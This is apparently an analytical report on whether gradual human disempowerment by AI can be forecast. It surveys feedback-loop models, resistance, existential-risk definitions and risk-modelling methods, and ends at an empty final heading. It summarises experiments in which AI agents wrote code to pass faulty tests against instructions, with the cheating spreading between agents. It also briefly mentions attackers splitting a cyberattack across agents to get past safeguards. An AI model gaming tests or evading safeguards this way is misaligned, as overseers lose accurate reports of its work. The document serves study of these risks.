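Raising the gain from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total loss, so small differences matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks the gain is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2. A third of that range is above 1, so the chance of runaway loss is one third. Moving the whole range down by 0.1 cuts the chance to one sixth, and moving it up by 0.1 raises it to one half. The forecaster is uncertain only about the gain, so there is no list of events to assess. News that a large bank had replaced its managers with AI would matter only if it changed the forecaster's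 estimate of the gain.

The claim that the loop gain is above 1 is either true or false, so it could serve as a premise. It would be hard to judge, because nobody can observe the gain directly, and it would not be enough for a forecast with a date, which also requires knowing how long each trip round the loop takes. If a trip takes ten years, an initial loss of 1 grows to a total of about 9.5 after seventy years with a gain of 1.05, and to about 6.7 with a gain of 0.95. Only the first total will eventually grow without limit, but the two are still similar at the end of the century. If a trip takes one year, the totals after seventy years are about 620 and 19.

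### Attempts to model the loop

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a model of one such loop, between human skill and reliance on AI. It has two variables, both running from 0 to 1: H is how skilled people are, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Park and colleagues start from three assumptions, which are that learning requires some existing skill, that it requires practice, and that people forget skills they don't use. They write these as

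dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The left side of each equation is a rate of change. In the first, α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε is a small ability to relearn a skill from nothing. In the second, K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (at a rate set by γ) and when other people delegate (δ). The feedback is positive because delegation erodes skill, and less skilled people have more reason to delegate.

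The equations have two stable outcomes when K is below 1. Depending on where they start, people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything. When K reaches 1, the skilled outcome stops being stable.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation, and skill fell steeply at a lower K, around 0.85. Average skill stayed above 0.8 for K below 0.80, but dropped to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They call this the enrichment paradox because better AI leaves people less capable. By their scoring of benchmark results, GPT-4 had already reached the threshold in March 2023.

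Park and colleagues have real data for the speed of forgetting. Students who used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower on a later exam without it, and endoscopists found 21% fewer growths after 12 weeks of AI assistance ended. The data on satellite navigation and airline pilots are rougher. For example, 38% of pilots failed some basic tasks in a simulator, which they treat as a 38% loss of skill. In all four cases, they calculated the rate of forgetting from a single figure for the decline, so the model was bound to fit that figure.

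A larger test uses 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the skill equation accounts for about 95% of the variation. But the researchers used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation and supplied it as an input instead of having the model calculate it. At most, the test covers whether skill falls as delegation rises, but not the other half of the loop, in which falling skill leads people to delegate more.

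The threshold therefore comes from the equations and from values that Park and colleagues chose, such as the strength of social pressure and the share of tasks that AI can do. It also depends on the simulated people's starting skill level, about 80% of full skill, because the model has two stable outcomes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports the rates of decay but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

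The claim that lost skill is practically irreversible looks weaker still. According to the supplement, people with no skill who stop using AI take about 2,000 time units to regain half of full skill. Solving the equation with the same values gives about 92, because learning speeds up once people have relearned a little. The model also covers only skill, and people who lose skill can still have influence in other ways, such as voting.

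*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models the decline of institutions' capacity to challenge decisions recommended by AI, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the baseline case, delegation reduces this capacity by up to 8% a year, and disuse by another 9%. Recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years in that case, 40 to 50 with slower erosion, and 8 to 12 with faster erosion. Sahoo takes the fact that this happens in every case as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But the equation multiplies each year's capacity by a number no greater than one to get the next year's, so capacity can never rise. Sahoo therefore assumes the decline and calculates only its timing.

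### Resistance

Jedlička similarly objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. He argues that they include only positive feedback, when in reality people would notice what was happening, argue about what it meant and try to change it.

Jedlička puts particular weight on how people interpret events. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over their work might mobilise long before it can. Jedlička calls the point at which such expectations start to redirect AI development a "social singularity", and he thinks it could come before any technical breakthrough. His precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers now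 at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries with different institutions will probably also respond differently, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

This is a serious gap in the scenarios, because negative feedback can determine whether a loss keeps growing. In the loop-gain illustration, suppose the gain would be 1.1 without resistance, so that a loss would grow without limit. If resistance lowers the gain to 0.8, the loss stops at five times its original size.

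But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and his own examples are mixed. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Some of his mechanisms would also speed the process up. For example, people whose jobs depend on AI companies, or who have grown attached to AI companions, might form a political bloc that defends further reliance on AI. He grants that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that the world might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

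The paper by Kulveit and colleagues came out before this critique but supports a reply to it, which is that AI would also erode people's means of resistance. Strikes, revolts and protest movements rely on society's need for human workers, soldiers and writers. AI would remove that need, so people could be angry and well organised and still have little leverage.

Suppose that people in the illustration start with 100 units of influence, and that resistance lowers the gain by 0.3 until they have lost 20 units, then collapses. An initial loss of 3 units grows to 15 and stops. An initial loss of 5 would have stopped at 25, but resistance collapses before then and the loss keeps growing. Both sides could therefore be right about their own mechanism. They disagree about whether people will resist while they still have enough power to stop the loss. Jedlička's point about expectations suggests that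 people might act early, but a loss that comes in small steps may give them no obvious occasion to do so.

Some negative feedback is already visible. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Texans also elected a senator who wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost $3.3 billion, and a governor who had called for a moratorium on data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

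These votes count against any scenario in which the public never pushes back, but they are weak evidence about the long run. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes them to anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions land use and local control. A company could answer many of these complaints by paying for its own power supply or building in another county. The measures restrict buildings, so an office in one of these towns can still replace its staff with AI that runs elsewhere. The voters also had all their usual political power, so we can't infer from the result what they could do after losing much of it.

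### When the parts don't predict the whole

Engineers have had a related debate about how to explain accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that explaining an accident as a chain of events misses much of what causes accidents in complex systems. An accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way in 1999, when its software treated a brief signal from sensors in its unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

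Leveson also discusses the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Several safety devices that should have contained the leak were out of service or inadequate. An analyst who multiplied the devices' separate chances of failure would have judged a joint failure almost impossible, but cost-cutting had weakened them all. Conditional probabilities can account for this shared cause, but Leveson also objects that pressure to cut costs acts continuously, so it has no natural place in a sequence of events, and that the analyst has to decide more or less arbitrarily where the sequence begins. She prefers to treat safety as a problem of control, and to ask who is supposed to keep the system within safe limits and whether they get the information they need. Those questions fit competitive catastrophe well, although answering them does not produce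 a probability.

Groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) have begun to have accidents of this kind. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from three recent cases that individually safe agents often don't make a safe group. In one case, hackers got past safeguards by dividing a cyberattack among several agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects some institutions to eventually be run entirely by agents, and acknowledges that it knows very little about how agents will behave together on a large scale.

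The most detailed experimental evidence comes from Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions told them to report such problems and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code anyway.

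Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work, and when it included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Other differences between the agents could partly explain that gap, but in the team experiments Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

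Nobody could have predicted the 30% from the 7%, but tests on single agents can still be useful. In one experiment, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Testers need to measure how an agent responds to the things it will encounter in a group, which is closer to a loop gain than to a failure rate.

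The experiments also showed negative feedback. In teams with one cheater and no labels on the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. As with human resistance, timing made a large difference. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The 44% is not a reliable estimate for other settings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The choice of model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Cheating might not have spread at all in a network of such agents.

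## What happens when there is no single decisive event?

Vaid could count the cheating agents because each one either wrote the forbidden code or didn't. It is much harder to say when a society has lost control of its future, especially if this happens gradually.

Much of the writing on existential risk assumes a moment of failure. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book lists three forms this could take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. None of these has to happen quickly, but Ord also wrote that he meant "a single decisive event", and that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the point where we failed". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes this passage in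 *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) and argues that it leaves out catastrophes that build up from smaller harms.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that the existential risk from AI is that of an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system. In the standard example, people give such a system the goal of making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make more of them. This scenario has a single cause whose effects reach every part of society, and nothing counteracts them.

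Under her accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each serious but survivable. These interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. She illustrates this with a story she calls the "perfect storm", set in 2040, by which time five problems have been growing for years:

- **Manipulation:** fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
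- **Insecurity:** criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous germs.
- **Surveillance and loss of trust:** democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens, who censor themselves.
- **Economic instability:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
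- **Loss of rights:** constant data collection has made breaches of privacy and discriminatory profiling routine.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

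This story still contains an event that a forecaster could use as a premise, a cyberattack that blacks out three continents by 2040. But the attack explains little about why society collapses. Suppose it has a 20% chance of happening, and would lead to permanent collapse 0.1% of the time in a healthy society and 30% of the time in a fragile one. The chance of collapse by this route is then 0.02% for the healthy society and 6% for the fragile one, and the difference comes entirely from earlier damage. A financial crash or a pandemic might also have triggered the collapse. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage makes a society fragile, and leaves the question of critical thresholds to later research.

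She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

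Vredenburgh uses this distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that Cappelen and colleagues' model of survival stories needs to become more complicated to cover other ways a catastrophe could happen. For example, a technical plateau would offer less protection against the perfect storm, which doesn't require superintelligence.

### Drift without a trigger

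Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence through many small changes in how institutions work, without any single transformative advance in AI. This process may not have even a final trigger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity, unlike an organised group, has no explicit goals and no central authority to capture. Humanity can therefore lose control through a long series of decisions to delegate, many of them reasonable, without any one moment standing out.

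A process like this can still count as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines several definitions, including one that compares two dates instead of looking for a moment. Let V(t) be the expected value of humanity's future given the real chances at time t, on a scale where immediate extinction is zero. A catastrophe occurs between t₁ and t₂ if

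V(t₁) − V(t₂) > α × V(t₁)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept itself is vague.

Suppose V starts at 100 in 2030 and falls by 2 points a year, reaching 20 in 2070. The loss over the whole period is 80%, which is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. The losses in the four decades are 20%, 25%, 33% and 50%, so with α at 50% there is a catastrophe between 2030 and 2070 but not in any single decade. The definition is consistent, but a forecaster who uses it has to choose both the dates and the fraction.

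### What a forecaster loses without an event

An event gives a forecaster a premise that is plainly true or false at a given date. People would probably agree on whether Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage had happened, even though that threshold is not perfectly precise. They might not agree on whether humans had "lost meaningful influence" by 2100. Suppose two forecasters both expect people to keep about 40% of their present influence, with the same uncertainty (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points). If one counts anything below 50% as a loss and the other anything below 20%, they will give probabilities of about 75% and 9%. Regulators may face a similar difficulty. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), harm can build up through everyday use of AI without any single event clearly breaking a rule.

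An event also makes conditional probabilities easier to judge, because it clearly separates what comes before from what comes after. Suppose a decline in human influence has a 2% chance of becoming permanent if it is small and a 60% chance if it is large. If nine-tenths of declines are small, the probability that a decline becomes permanent is about 8%, but if half are small, it is 31%. The forecaster has to know the mix of small and large declines, which the condition "a decline has begun" does not specify. Carlsmith's premise has a milder version of this problem, because power-seeking AI could do far more than a trillion dollars of damage.

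The world may also cross back over the dividing line. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries, and Jedlička expects gradual trajectories to branch, reverse or change abruptly. For example, the statement "People have lost most of their influence" could be true in 2050, false in 2060 and true again in 2080.

Third, an event provides a moment when someone can score the forecast. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 75% scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. If nobody can agree on what happened, the forecast can't be scored and the forecaster can't learn from mistakes.

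Slow cultural change could make agreement even harder. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so people whose values AI had gradually changed might never feel they had lost anything. Judges in 2100 could honestly report that all was well. Forecasters can partly guard against this by writing down their criteria now, but future judges would still have to apply them and might consider them old-fashioned.

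Some of these difficulties remain even when there is a decisive event. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent. Only its inner circle knows that the rule is permanent, so everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Outsiders can date the takeover, but they can't confirm that it was an existential catastrophe. If the forecast was of extinction, no one would be left to score it. The main advantage of a takeover scenario is that people could check its earlier steps while there was still something to learn from them.

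### Rich but not in charge

Like Duvenaud's estimate, a forecast of gradual disempowerment depends on which futures count as catastrophes. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment (comfort with little say) and absolute disempowerment (loss of basic needs or freedoms) in each of their three systems:

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or state payments, while AI makes more and more of the economic decisions | People struggle to afford necessities because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy |
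| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI produces most of what people read and watch | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but voters have little effect on policy | Citizens live under laws they can't understand, and the state treats them as a threat or a nuisance |

They cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce and share remarkable work, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them.

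A single trajectory can pass through both conditions. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share of income going to people falls from 100% to 5%. If the population stays the same, people are then five times richer. If growth then stops and their share falls to 0.5%, they have half what they started with. Rising land and energy prices could make them poor even sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the first stage a catastrophe because they think humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct resources to its own ends, even if nobody's quality of life fell. Their view is a natural reading of Ord's definition, though Cappelen and colleagues exclude some futures of this kind. Someone who judges a future by living standards would not consider the first stage a catastrophe. A forecaster who thought the first stage was 60% likely and the second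 5% likely could therefore report either number as the probability of catastrophe.

### Three questions in one number

A single probability of "catastrophic disempowerment" combines judgements about how far human influence will fall, whether people can reverse the fall, and whether the result will be bad. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the first two, with one quantity for how much influence people have at a given time and another for their chance of avoiding a permanent loss. They also note that calling the loss existential involves a value judgement about which forms of influence matter.

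In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects people to end up doing almost none of the work or decision-making, and thinks this could be very good if AI is well aligned. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to better decision-makers could be a grave mistake. Aligned AI could also increase people's effective control, much as a patient may get more of what they want by leaving the surgery to a surgeon. The number of decisions people make for themselves would then be a poor measure of their influence.

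*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that a future outside human control could be good, but argues that a good outcome would be very hard to achieve and wouldn't happen by default. It looks especially unlikely if people lose control unintentionally. This is compatible with Davidson's point, which depends on AI being well aligned.

Davidson also doubts that influence would fall so far for everyone. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income will still go to humans, although probably to only a few of them. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful states and companies could lose control when they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. Kulveit and colleagues counter that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. But that power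 went to other humans, and few people today would call the change a catastrophe.

Davidson argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage people's means of correcting it. How permanent a loss is also depends on how much time is allowed for recovery. If a disempowered humanity had a 5% chance of regaining control in each decade, it would have a 40% chance within a century and a 92% chance within five centuries. Greaves argues that a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown should still count as an existential catastrophe, so a loss can count as permanent even if recovery is possible.

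Two people can give the same total for different reasons. Suppose one gives a 90% chance that human influence will fall very far, an 80% chance that such a fall will be permanent, and a 10% chance that a permanent fall will be bad. Another gives 15%, 60% and 80%. Multiplying each set gives 7.2%. The first person expects AI to run the world well, so they would care most about its values. The second expects people to stay in charge but thinks losing control would probably be a disaster, so they would care most about preventing it.

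### Gradual processes that people already quantify

Probabilities can be estimated without a decisive event, as they are for chronic kidney disease. Kidneys usually fail slowly, and nothing sudden happens on the day a patient's test result crosses the line that doctors call kidney failure. Doctors can still estimate a patient's chance of reaching that stage within five years, because they can measure how well the kidneys filter blood and have records of many thousands of earlier patients with similar results. It also helps that they all use the same cut-off, even though it is partly a convention.

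Climate change is closer to gradual disempowerment because there is only one Earth to observe. Kasirzadeh compares the two because each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. She also quotes Ord's remark that with climate change "the major uncertainty lies in just how bad it will be". Climate scientists therefore forecast a range of temperatures rather than asking whether warming will happen. Anyone who wants a probability can pick a level, such as 3°C by 2100, and ask how much of the range lies above it, even if they don't think anything special happens at exactly that level.

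Forecasts of global warming rest on thermometer readings going back to the nineteenth century, evidence of much older climates and well-tested physics. There is much less evidence for estimating the probability that warming would destroy civilisation, because no industrial society has lived through several degrees of it. To estimate the existential risk from a gradual change, forecasters therefore need both to measure the change and to know how it could lead to catastrophe.

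Gradual disempowerment has part of the first ingredient, a measured variable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that, besides labour's share of income, forecasters could track AI's share of the economy and how much popular culture humans still create. But there is no agreed measure of overall human influence, and they admit that they lack external reference points for judging how well many social systems serve people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment on a smaller scale, in people's real use of chatbots, but distinguishes it from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. To link the two, a forecaster would need to know how changes in individual conversations add up to changes in institutions.

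The larger gap is in the historical record. Oil states, English landowners and Indigenous peoples each show one part of the process, but in every case other people held the power that some had lost or lacked. No society has ever stopped needing human work and thought. Climate scientists can use physics to study conditions that have no precedent, but there is no comparably reliable theory of how institutions behave when they no longer depend on people.

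Gradualness alone therefore does not prevent quantification. The lack of measurements and past cases is a bigger obstacle, and much of it also applies to misaligned takeover, since no AI system has ever taken over a society. Having an event to describe helped Carlsmith write clear premises but gave him no evidence about how likely they were. He and the superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight on the probability that trillion-dollar failures would go on to disempower nearly everyone.

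## Can a stepwise estimate be built anyway?

Engineers estimating the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant had very few past accidents to count, so they broke the accident into parts. The best-known early result is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Professional AI risk modelers still borrow from the study.

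### How engineers estimate rare accidents

To draw an event tree, engineers begin with something that could start an accident, such as a break in a cooling pipe. For each safety system, they then add one branch where it works and one where it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, that emergency cooling fails after 1 in 100 breaks, and that the containment building fails in 1 in 10 of those cases. Applying the chain rule again, engineers multiply the frequency of breaks by the two failure probabilities and find that the plant releases radiation by this route about once in a million years.

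A fault tree of the cooling system can supply the 1 in 100 figure. Suppose emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or it loses electricity. If each pump has an independent 5% chance of failing, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the electricity fails 0.75% of the time, the total is about 1%. The tree also shows engineers where to spend money, since the power supply accounts for three-quarters of the risk.

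Numbers like these are believable when engineers have a blueprint of the plant and long experience with pumps. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes people can specify in advance how a system might fail. They think this is a poor fit for large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, because people use these models in open-ended settings. The models' mistakes can be hard to spot in their output, and nobody can easily inspect how they reach a decision.

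A society that relies on such models is even harder to analyse this way. It has no blueprint, and its safety systems include regulators, courts and elections, which AI may weaken.

### How far professional models of AI risk reach

The most fully worked-out method for AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency with which a dangerous sequence of events begins, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm it then does. Their method has six steps:

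1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk, for example by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate, such as the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
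5. Ask experts how much a model with given scores would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing many random values from the experts' ranges, to get a spread of possible totals.

In an invented example, twenty criminal groups each attempt ten cyberattacks a year. An attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of the 200 attempts succeed. Each success does $5 million in damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate of the last stage from 10% to 25%, the expected damage rises to $50 million. Anyone who doubts that estimate can look for the number they disagree with, and a year later they can compare the estimate with the actual damage.

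Regulators can also set a limit on a number like this. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would keep a plane from safely continuing its flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. They also intend it to cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but do not claim it works for "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment begins with this kind of disruption.

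Murray and colleagues don't explain the exclusion at length, but their formula suggests a reason. It suits harms that are attempted many times, with each attempt either succeeding or failing. Gradual disempowerment isn't attempted repeatedly, and if it happens to the whole world, it will happen once. There is also much less data on it than on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues report that another team studying AI's effect on cyberattacks could draw on more than 12,000 real incidents, yet still consider data on harm from AI too scarce to validate most risk models.

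*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues limit the paper to catastrophic misuse through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to parts of the risk of losing control of AI. They exclude worker displacement, but note that some of their questions may apply there too. Even within these limits, they find no consensus on the best methods. European rules call for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but don't define the term.

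One of the two approaches they compare uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables feeding into it. The networks can represent dependence between steps, which a simple list handles badly. But the number of probabilities grows quickly as variables are added, and experts struggle to give reliable values. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so the economy and the state would each need a separate variable for every period, which again means hundreds of probabilities.

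Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision in their 2025 framework, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Instead of a single percentage, an assessor chooses from broad bands of odds that span orders of magnitude, and combines the likelihood with a level of severity that runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. Murray and colleagues report the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

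P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given the capability) × P(harm given misuse)

This is a stepwise estimate with three premises. Bands suit weak evidence because nobody has to defend 3% against 4%, but they don't help with choosing the premises. In a gradual scenario people may use AI exactly as its makers intended, so the middle premise would have to mean something other than misuse. Murray and colleagues also warn that the framework, which covers hazards very systematically, can leave assessors with an overwhelming choice of scenarios.

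*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks, including gradual loss of control. Chin maps a path from hazard to harm for each risk and classifies the risks along seven dimensions. The two most relevant here are polarity, which is whether harm comes from a single agent or from interactions among several, and linearity, which is whether causes lead to effects directly or through feedback and cascades. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as single-agent and linear. By the same definitions, gradual disempowerment is multi-agent and non-linear.

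Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks, and for non-linear ones he suggests techniques such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which grew out of Leveson's work on safety as a problem of control. He puts no probabilities on his pathways, and says he is mapping how harm could come about rather than building a quantitative model. His maps could still help someone write a list of premises, because they make it harder to skip a step.

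### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, started from the final outcome and asked people what would change their estimates of it. The outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, named events that would noticeably change the estimate, and said how large the change would be. A team of question writers then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

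The events in a conditional tree don't have to be necessary steps towards catastrophe. The tree covers futures with and without each event, so it includes catastrophes that happen by other routes, which a list of premises leaves out. But it doesn't explain how catastrophe would come about, since a question can be useful simply because its answer is a symptom of trouble.

One of the questions comes close to gradual disempowerment. An expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their own lives in some area of administration, causes significant harm, and meets an inadequate response. The question writers called this "administrative disempowerment". It comes true if, by 2030, AI systems in any one country do at least one of the following:

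- stop at least 1% of the population from reaching all or a significant part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, if the country is a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
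- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from some kinds of housing or jobs, or from some areas, for at least a year

The definition turns a vague worry about lost control into something an observer could check. The paper also compares some thresholds with existing restrictions. For example, the 5% threshold is roughly double the share of voting-age Americans who can't vote because of a criminal conviction, which is about 2.5%.

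But the expert's warning shot included an inadequate response, and the finished question doesn't mention any response. A country that froze a million bank accounts, discovered the error after a year and replaced the system could count the same as one that never fixed it. A dictator could also meet the question's conditions by using AI to enforce his own blacklist. The people on the list would lose freedom, but the dictator would still be in control.

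Eight superforecasters sceptical of AI risk and 11 experts worried about it then judged some of the questions. On average, the superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment a 16% chance and the experts gave it 37%. McCaslin and colleagues also asked how much more likely extinction would be if the event happened. The table gives the answers for this question and three others related to competition or weakening institutions.

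| Event | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: change in extinction risk | Experts: chance of event | Experts: change in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | × 13 | 37% | × 1.9 |
| AI arms race with no clear winner by 2030 | 39% | × 1.0 | 38% | × 1.1 |
| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level, by 2050 | 21% | × 1.3 | 46% | × 1.2 |
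| Collapse in US charitable giving, or sharp rise in corruption or autocracy, by 2050 | 31% | × 1.0 | 43% | × 0.9 |

The superforecasters' average factor of 13 is misleading because it comes mostly from one person, who gave administrative disempowerment only a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven multiplied their risk by about 1 on average, and (7 × 1 + 100) / 8 is about 13. So most of this group thought such an event would barely change their estimates of extinction risk. The experts' average factor of 1.9 would raise their average estimate from 17% to about 32%. Only five experts answered this question, and one who tripled their estimate helped to raise the average factor.

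Evidence of an arms race barely changed either group's forecasts, which is surprising given how much weight Critch and others put on competition. The forecasters may still have considered competition dangerous. The question was about signs such as high government spending on AI in both the United States and China, or heavy private investment with no dominant company, and people who already expect rivalry may learn little from seeing it. The final question was also about extinction, and someone could expect competition to leave humans alive but powerless.

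McCaslin and colleagues also tried to account for dependence between events. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four possible events: administrative disempowerment, cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction, developers having to shut down an AI for seeking power, and more than a million unintended deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its original level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. The experts didn't do this exercise because it was too laborious.

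Forecasters found even the simpler questions difficult. They often began with answers that contradicted each other, implying that an event followed by extinction was more likely than extinction itself. There is also little evidence that anyone forecasts well more than a few years ahead. The method's final question could be about a permanent loss of human influence instead of extinction, provided forecasters first agreed on how to recognise such a loss.

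### A worked estimate

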